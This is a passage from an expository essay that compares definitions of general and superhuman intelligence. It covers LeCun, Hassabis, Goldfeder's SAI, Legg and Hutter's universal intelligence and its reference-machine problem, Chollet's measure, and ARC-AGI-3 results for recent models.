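Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, criticize the assumption that all possible problems are equally likely. If all possible histories of the sky's color were equally likely, a thousand years of blue skies would leave green just as likely as blue tomorrow. They propose giving more weight to simpler problems, those that a shorter computer program can describe, and prove that some algorithm then does better than chance, a result they call "extremely weak". They also describe a method that picks the simplest rule that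 fits the examples. It has much stronger guarantees on structured problems, but no computer can carry it out exactly.

There is also evidence that real problems have this kind of structure. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) explain in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that random data almost never compress, since at most about one string of bits in 500 has a description ten or more bits shorter than itself. Yet when they used trained neural networks to compress the labels in real datasets, most sets of labels shrank well below their original size. They also trained networks designed for images on tables of data with no spatial structure, such as records of airline delays. The networks learned these too, and the team proved limits on their error rates for unseen cases. One kind of learner can therefore work in very different fields, because the fields have more in common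 than the theorem assumes.

The No Free Lunch theorem counts against a machine that learns everything equally well, but it doesn't show that humans are specialized in any sense that matters here. Averaged over all possible problems, a person, a mouse and a coin toss predict unseen cases equally well, so the theorem gives no basis for ranking them by generality. Most of the problems on which everyone fails are also just noise. LeCun told Manyika that almost everything is random by any measure of complexity.

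Goldfeder and colleagues have a better argument that doesn't need the theorem. A system with fixed energy and computation has less of both for each task as the number of tasks grows, so a specialist should beat it. They cite AlphaFold, which made large gains by concentrating on protein structure. The strength of this argument depends on how much learning one task helps with another. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure and hurt when they compete for capacity. The results of Goldblum and colleagues don't settle the matter, because reusing one design for many jobs is different from training one system to do them all. But even a system that came second to a specialist at every task would still be general in the ordinary sense.

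### Hassabis's reply

Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, answered LeCun on X in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes him calling LeCun "just plain incorrect" and accusing him of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialize to some degree in what it learns. But he regards brains and today's large AI models as approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealized computer with unlimited memory that can run any program. Hassabis argued that the architecture of brains and these models could in principle learn anything computable "given enough time and memory (and data)". He granted that Carlsen may not play chess perfectly, but found it remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all, let alone science and the 747.

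Goldfeder and colleagues reply that humans have neither universal intelligence nor the general intelligence Hassabis describes. They doubt that brains are approximately Turing machines, but say it wouldn't matter if they were. With finite memory, time and attention, people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

They are right that being able to learn something in principle is too weak a standard. A good example from LeCun's conversation with Manyika is the General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed in the 1950s. The idea was that a machine able to check proposed solutions could solve any problem by searching for one, but for most interesting problems the search takes impossibly long. A program that tried every answer in turn would be very general if it had unlimited time, but nobody would call it intelligent. In their reply, however, they then measure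 people against all possible problems, a standard that nothing can meet.

The two sides agree that a brain is finite and has to specialize to some degree. They disagree about how wide a range of worthwhile tasks people can learn in a realistic time, and about whether that range should be called "general". The breadth of that range is partly an empirical question, but it also depends on whether we consider one brain or a civilization, since no individual could design and build a 747 from nothing.

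### How far SAI escapes the human reference

Goldfeder and colleagues define SAI as intelligence "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do". It must also be able to adapt to tasks outside the human domain "that have utility". They measure it by how fast a system learns new skills. They expect this goal to favor models of how the world works and self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting parts of its data. LeCun is now working on both, although the definition doesn't require either.

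The last part of the definition improves on definitions based only on tasks people can do. A machine that could model every chemical process in a cell would be very valuable, but a list of human abilities would not include that ability. LeCun is right if his second claim is that such a list leaves out too much.

The rest of the definition still relies on people. "Any task humans can do" takes most of the tasks from what people can do, and "exceed humans" sets the pass mark above human performance. That pass mark is higher than the one in most definitions of AGI, but it is vague, since it could mean beating a typical person or the world champion. Only the unit of measurement, learning speed, doesn't depend on people. Nobody could establish that a system exceeds humans without comparing the two, yet Goldfeder and colleagues reject Chollet's view that researchers should measure progress against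 human intelligence.

The term "utility" probably also makes the definition depend on people. It is meant to exclude an endless supply of useless tasks, but Goldfeder and colleagues leave it undefined. They mention economic value and agreement within society as candidates, and call the choice largely irrelevant to their argument. The choice matters a great deal to the definition, however, because it determines which nonhuman tasks count, and people would decide that under either candidate. Even the human part of the scope is unsettled, since the paper's abstract limits it to "anything important that we can do" while the formal definition covers any task.

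SAI also does poorly on the third of its inventors' own tests. The inventors fault OpenAI's definition for needing an ever-growing set of benchmarks, but testing whether a system can learn *any* human task also requires a wide sample of tasks. Measuring learning speed doesn't remove the problem, because if one system learns languages quickly and carpentry slowly, and another does the reverse, someone has to decide how much each skill counts. The definition also sets no time limit, so a system that took a century to learn a task might qualify.

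The paper's slogan is that the AI that folds our proteins shouldn't be the AI that folds our laundry. This is compatible with SAI, because a system doesn't have to master every task at once. One copy could specialize in proteins and another in laundry. But this closely resembles the second sense in which people call humans general, which is that they can specialize in whatever is needed. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge the similarity and object only to calling the human version general.

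### Cognitive science

The cognitive scientist and AI researcher Melanie Mitchell partly supports LeCun. In *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, an essay in *Science*, Mitchell (2024) reports that her field has no rigorous definition of general intelligence and no consensus on how far humans have it. She thinks most cognitive scientists would agree that intelligence combines general and specialized abilities, most of them suited to a particular evolutionary niche. This supports LeCun's point about evolution but not his conclusion that human intelligence isn't general at all, since some of these abilities are general.

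Mitchell's other objections also apply to SAI. Many who study biological intelligence doubt that anyone can separate its "cognitive" part from bodily and emotional experience and capture it in a machine without a body. A person's intelligence also depends heavily on other people and on culture, so the abilities of an isolated brain are an odd thing to measure. Mitchell later convened a working group on AGI with the neuroscientist John Krakauer. In the Santa Fe Institute's *Looking at AGI through the lens of natural intelligence*, she says cognitive scientists see intelligence as "much broader than just solving tasks". SAI changes which tasks count and rewards learning them quickly, but it still defines intelligence by tasks.

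Mitchell doesn't offer a replacement, but she suggests that a science of AI might resemble astrobiology, in which researchers have to predict what life on other planets would be like without having seen any. Such a science would need theories based on general principles, because the one well-studied example might be unusual.

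## Attempts to define intelligence without reference to humans

*Universal Intelligence* (2007), by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, is the best-known attempt to define intelligence without reference to humans. Legg and Hutter wanted one scale for humans, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots. They thought a scale like IQ, which ranks each person against others, would work badly for machines, because some machines may be many orders of magnitude better than others and the average would shift with every advance in technology.

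### Universal intelligence

"Universal Intelligence: A Definition of Machine Intelligence" (Legg and Hutter, 2007) informally defines intelligence as a measure of "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then expresses each part of that definition mathematically.

An agent is anything that receives signals from an environment and chooses actions. The signals include a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, but what earns reward depends on the environment. People train dogs in much the same way, using rewards because they can't explain the goal in words.

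One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a game in which a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show. A correct guess earns a reward of 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. If the coins are fair, a player who always guesses one head is right half the time and has an expected total of 0.5. A player who guesses at random between zero, one and two is right a third of the time and has an expected total of about 0.33. This expected total, *V*, is the agent's score in that environment. Legg and Hutter require that the total reward in any environment never exceed 1, so that no environment outweighs the others just because its rewards are larger.

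They count every environment whose workings a computer program can describe, including those that involve chance. There are infinitely many, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones, and measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, *K*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes something. A string of a trillion zeros has a low *K*, because a short program can print it, while a trillion random digits almost certainly have a high one. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight:

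Universal intelligence = the sum, over all environments, of 2⁻ᴷ × *V*

The preference for simplicity comes from Occam's razor, the principle of choosing the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, the expected answer on an intelligence test for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although Legg and Hutter give a more complicated formula that also fits the sequence and leads to 58.

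Suppose, for example, that there are only three environments, with *K* equal to 2, 3 and 10. Their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/1024. A learner that earns 0.6 in each of the two simple environments and nothing in the complex one scores 0.6 × (1/4 + 1/8) = 0.225. A specialist that earns 1 in the complex environment and nothing elsewhere scores 1/1024, or about 0.001. These values of *K* are invented, because nobody can compute the real ones. Proving that a program is the shortest requires knowing what every shorter program does, and there is no general way to tell which of them will ever finish running.

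Deep Blue would get a very low score for the same reason as the specialist. Legg and Hutter argue that it would rank below a crude program that just keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards. They are unsure how people would score. A person should do well in extremely simple environments, but much of the brain is specialized for processing sensory data, so they suggest that a human's score may be "not that high compared to some machine learning algorithms". LeCun could therefore be right about humans without undermining this definition, because the formula does not depend on people being general.

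Goldfeder and colleagues dismissed the definition as infeasible because every real system has finite resources. Only AIXI, an idealized agent that Hutter had devised earlier, can get the highest possible score, and no computer can run it. But a scale can be useful even if nothing real reaches the top of it. Engineers measure the speed of spacecraft, for example, even though no spacecraft can reach the speed of light.

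Measuring the score is a more serious problem. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating it by generating random programs, treating each as an environment and testing the agent in a sample of them. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) tries to turn the definition into a practical test and acknowledges that this isn't straightforward. Even a perfect test would only give a number between 0 and 1. The definition has no threshold for AGI, so it can rank two systems without establishing whether either is an AGI.

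### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, or what Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Switching machines changes *K* by no more than a fixed number of bits, because adding a translator lets a program written for one machine run on another. *K* is therefore fairly stable for long strings, where a few extra bits hardly matter. Universal intelligence is much more sensitive to the choice of machine, because each bit added to or removed from *K* halves or doubles an environment's weight, and the environments with the shortest programs contribute most of the score.

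A second reference machine could use the single digit 1 to start the complex environment from the earlier example and require an eight-digit code in front of every other program. The two simple environments would then have *K* equal to 10 and 11, and the complex one would have *K* equal to 1.

| | *K* on first machine | *K* on second machine | Learner's reward | Specialist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
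| First simple environment | 2 | 10 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Second simple environment | 3 | 11 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Complex environment | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Score on first machine** | | | **0.225** | **0.001** |
| **Score on second machine** | | | **0.0009** | **0.5** |

Neither agent has changed, but the specialist now scores more than 500 times as much as the learner.

Legg and Hutter knew in 2007 that rankings could change in this way, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines if the reference machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that without some such restriction the effect has almost no limit. For any strategy that a computer can carry out, even doing nothing, there is a reference machine on which it scores as close as one likes to the highest possible score. For doing nothing, this is a machine whose shortest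 programs describe a world that gives no further reward to any agent that does something. AIXI gets the top score on the reference machine it was designed for, but on another its score can be close to zero while other agents score close to 1.

Bad starting assumptions are less of a problem for prediction than for action. Someone who starts with odd assumptions about the weather still sees what the weather does and can correct those assumptions. An agent that has to act may keep a bad assumption forever, because it may never try the action that would show the assumption is wrong.

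Leike and Hutter call the score "entirely subjective", although Hutter helped invent the measure. They also describe the machines in their proofs as unnatural, so allowing only natural machines might rescue the measure, but by 2015 nobody had found a satisfactory way to do this. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to identify the machines that others can imitate most easily. His method needed a stable average over all machines, and no such average exists. Another proposal is to allow only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine. Someone must still choose the standard machine, and the eight-digit code in the example shows that a short translator in one direction still allows a great deal of bias.

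*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the aim of tying intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but makes a broader objection by rejecting the appeal to Occam's razor. However, some unequal weighting is unavoidable because nobody can spread weight evenly over infinitely many environments.

Universal intelligence therefore isn't objective in the way its inventors hoped, but it is still independent of humans. A committee could settle on a reference machine by convention, as committees have settled on the length of a meter, without considering what people can do. The choice would serve the same purpose as the list of tasks in other definitions, because it determines which environments count and how much. If the committee rejected a machine because idle agents scored higher on it than agents that learn, the committee would be relying on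 a view of intelligence that it held before it had a formula.

### Skill-acquisition efficiency

François Chollet, who proposed his own measure of intelligence while at Google, thinks that the search for one absolute scale is a mistake and that most AI tests measure the wrong thing. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that developers can "buy" as much skill as they like without making a system any more intelligent.

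Developers can make a program skilled at a task by building in knowledge, as the engineers who programmed Deep Blue did, or by giving it data. For example, a program could store every situation it has met in a video game along with a good response, and handle a new situation by looking up the most similar one. Given unlimited practice, it could master any such game and still be useless at the next. Chollet's real example is OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. When OpenAI opened it to the public, players who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

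Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so anyone who plays it well must have learned it, and could presumably have learned other things. A chess program may have no such ability. Chollet therefore measures how efficiently a system acquires skills. Leaving out some averaging over possible courses of training, each task contributes

value × skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

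and the system's intelligence is the average over a chosen scope of tasks. "Skill" here is the level that counts as solving the task, and "value" is how much we care about solving it.

Priors are what the system knows about the task before training, measured as a fraction of the shortest program that solves it. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives during training, measured against the same program. If one learner understands everything after ten lessons and another needs a hundred, the last ninety count as experience only for the slower learner. Generalization difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the solution is still missing, given the system's starting knowledge and the simplest behavior that would have been perfect in training. If repeating that behavior is enough to pass the test, the difficulty is zero and the task adds nothing to the score.

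Suppose two systems solve a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.5, value and skill are both 1, and each system starts with priors of 0.2. The first needs experience of 0.3, so it scores 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3) = 1. The second has to see the same things repeatedly, which raises its experience to 0.8 and lowers its score to 0.5. A third system that began with 95% of the solution built in could score no more than about 0.05, because built-in knowledge raises the denominator and leaves less to generalize.

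Chollet defines these quantities using the same kind of program length as Legg and Hutter, so nobody can calculate them exactly, and they too depend on the reference machine when tasks have short solutions. He offers the formula as a guide for research and test design, not as the one true definition.

### Where people come back in

Chollet's formula does not mention humans. It works for any scope, including one made up entirely of chemistry problems that no person could solve. However, Chollet does refer to humans when he chooses the scope.

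He agrees with LeCun that humans are specialized. He compares the mind to the body, which evolved for running on the savanna and can also climb Everest and play basketball, but would not survive on most known planets. Human minds have sharp limits too. People are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but worse than one of the simplest algorithms at finding the longest route. They handle puzzles well in two dimensions, less well in three, and hardly at all in four.

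LeCun concludes from this that human intelligence is a poor target. Chollet concludes that all intelligence is relative to some scope. Because the tasks relevant to humans are the only scope researchers can meaningfully assess for now, he argues that they should measure progress against people. He explicitly rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to do without a human frame of reference, calling such a frame "not only legitimate" but "necessary".

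The first step of that argument is strong, and the trouble with reference machines supports it, since choosing a machine means choosing a scope. The last step is weaker, because the argument shows that a measure needs some scope but not that the scope has to be human. For example, a laboratory can assess a system's progress at predicting protein structures, which people don't do unaided. Chollet allows for this by writing "at this time", and he accepts that machines may one day have a broader scope than ours. SAI adopts his emphasis on learning skills efficiently but is meant to include such tasks from the start.

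Chollet's conditions for a fair comparison also refer to people. Because nobody can fully measure a system's prior knowledge, he recommends comparing only systems whose prior knowledge is similar. A test that includes humans should therefore rely on knowledge people seem to be born with, such as that objects persist and that some things pursue goals, along with a basic grasp of small numbers and geometry. His original test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of colored-grid puzzles that require no language or schooling.

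### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the successors to that test, defines AGI as the ability "to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". This definition takes both the tasks and the pass mark from humans, and the latest test, ARC-AGI-3, also takes its unit of measurement from them.

The test launched in March 2026 and consists of small turn-based games with no instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the aim by trying things. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation first gave the games to about 500 members of the public. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. An early scoring formula, described in BestHub's *Humans Achieve 100% While Top AI Models Score Below 0.4% on ARC‑AGI‑3*, divides this baseline by the AI's number of actions and squares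 the result, up to a maximum of 1. A system that takes ten times as many actions as the baseline scores 1%.

The foundation reports that humans can solve all of the games, but this means only that each game was solved by some people. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists one game that only two of 12 players finished. Because people who fail a level don't affect its baseline, the baseline on hard levels reflects the few who succeeded rather than a typical person.

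R&D World reports that every leading model scored below 1% at launch. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup, in which a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% with a setup that preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. In a run with the second setup, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games.

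OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already drawn attention to the setup in July, with an earlier model. The gap has persisted in newer models. The December results below come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) also reports the first perfect score.

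| Model | Standard setup | Setup that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not given |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard setup, which treats all companies' models alike. The other setup seems fairer in one respect for comparing models with people, because a person doesn't lose their train of thought between moves. Neither setup exactly matches the human test, because the people had no scratch pad for notes.

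Astra's result is the best evidence so far that a machine can learn something unfamiliar with less trial and error than people need. But it is an incomplete measure of intelligence in Chollet's sense. His formula divides by priors as well as experience, and counting actions captures only the experience gained inside the game, not what the model learned in training. In 2019 Chollet advised against using such tests on systems that start with more knowledge than the test assumes. The human players also brought years of experience to the games, quite possibly including other video games, but nobody has measured how that experience compares with the model's training.

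ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI. It warned at launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, and it points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. Its next test, ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027, is meant to require new ideas. A human baseline for that test may be harder to find, since most people rarely have to come up with new ideas.

### Legg's later definitions

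Legg now also defines AGI by what people can do. He co-wrote Levels of AGI, and in a December 2025 interview on Google DeepMind's podcast he distinguished two stages. "Minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive things people can typically do. "Full AGI" can do everything human cognition makes possible, including exceptional achievements such as new theories in physics or great works of music.

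He gives a practical reason for where he sets the lower threshold. A system that can't do things we expect of an ordinary person doesn't seem to have general intelligence yet. But if the threshold were much higher, many people would fail it, even though we think of people as having general intelligence.

This is compatible with his 2007 work, because universal intelligence is a scale with no threshold for AGI, and minimal AGI provides one. Legg could have used a typical person's universal intelligence as the threshold, if anyone could measure it. But a machine might match that total by excelling in environments that mean nothing to us, and still be unable to follow a conversation. A threshold that lists what people can typically do excludes such a machine.

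Despite the names, a system could manage some of the exceptional achievements before it reaches minimal AGI, because machines can master tasks that people find hard before tasks that people find easy.
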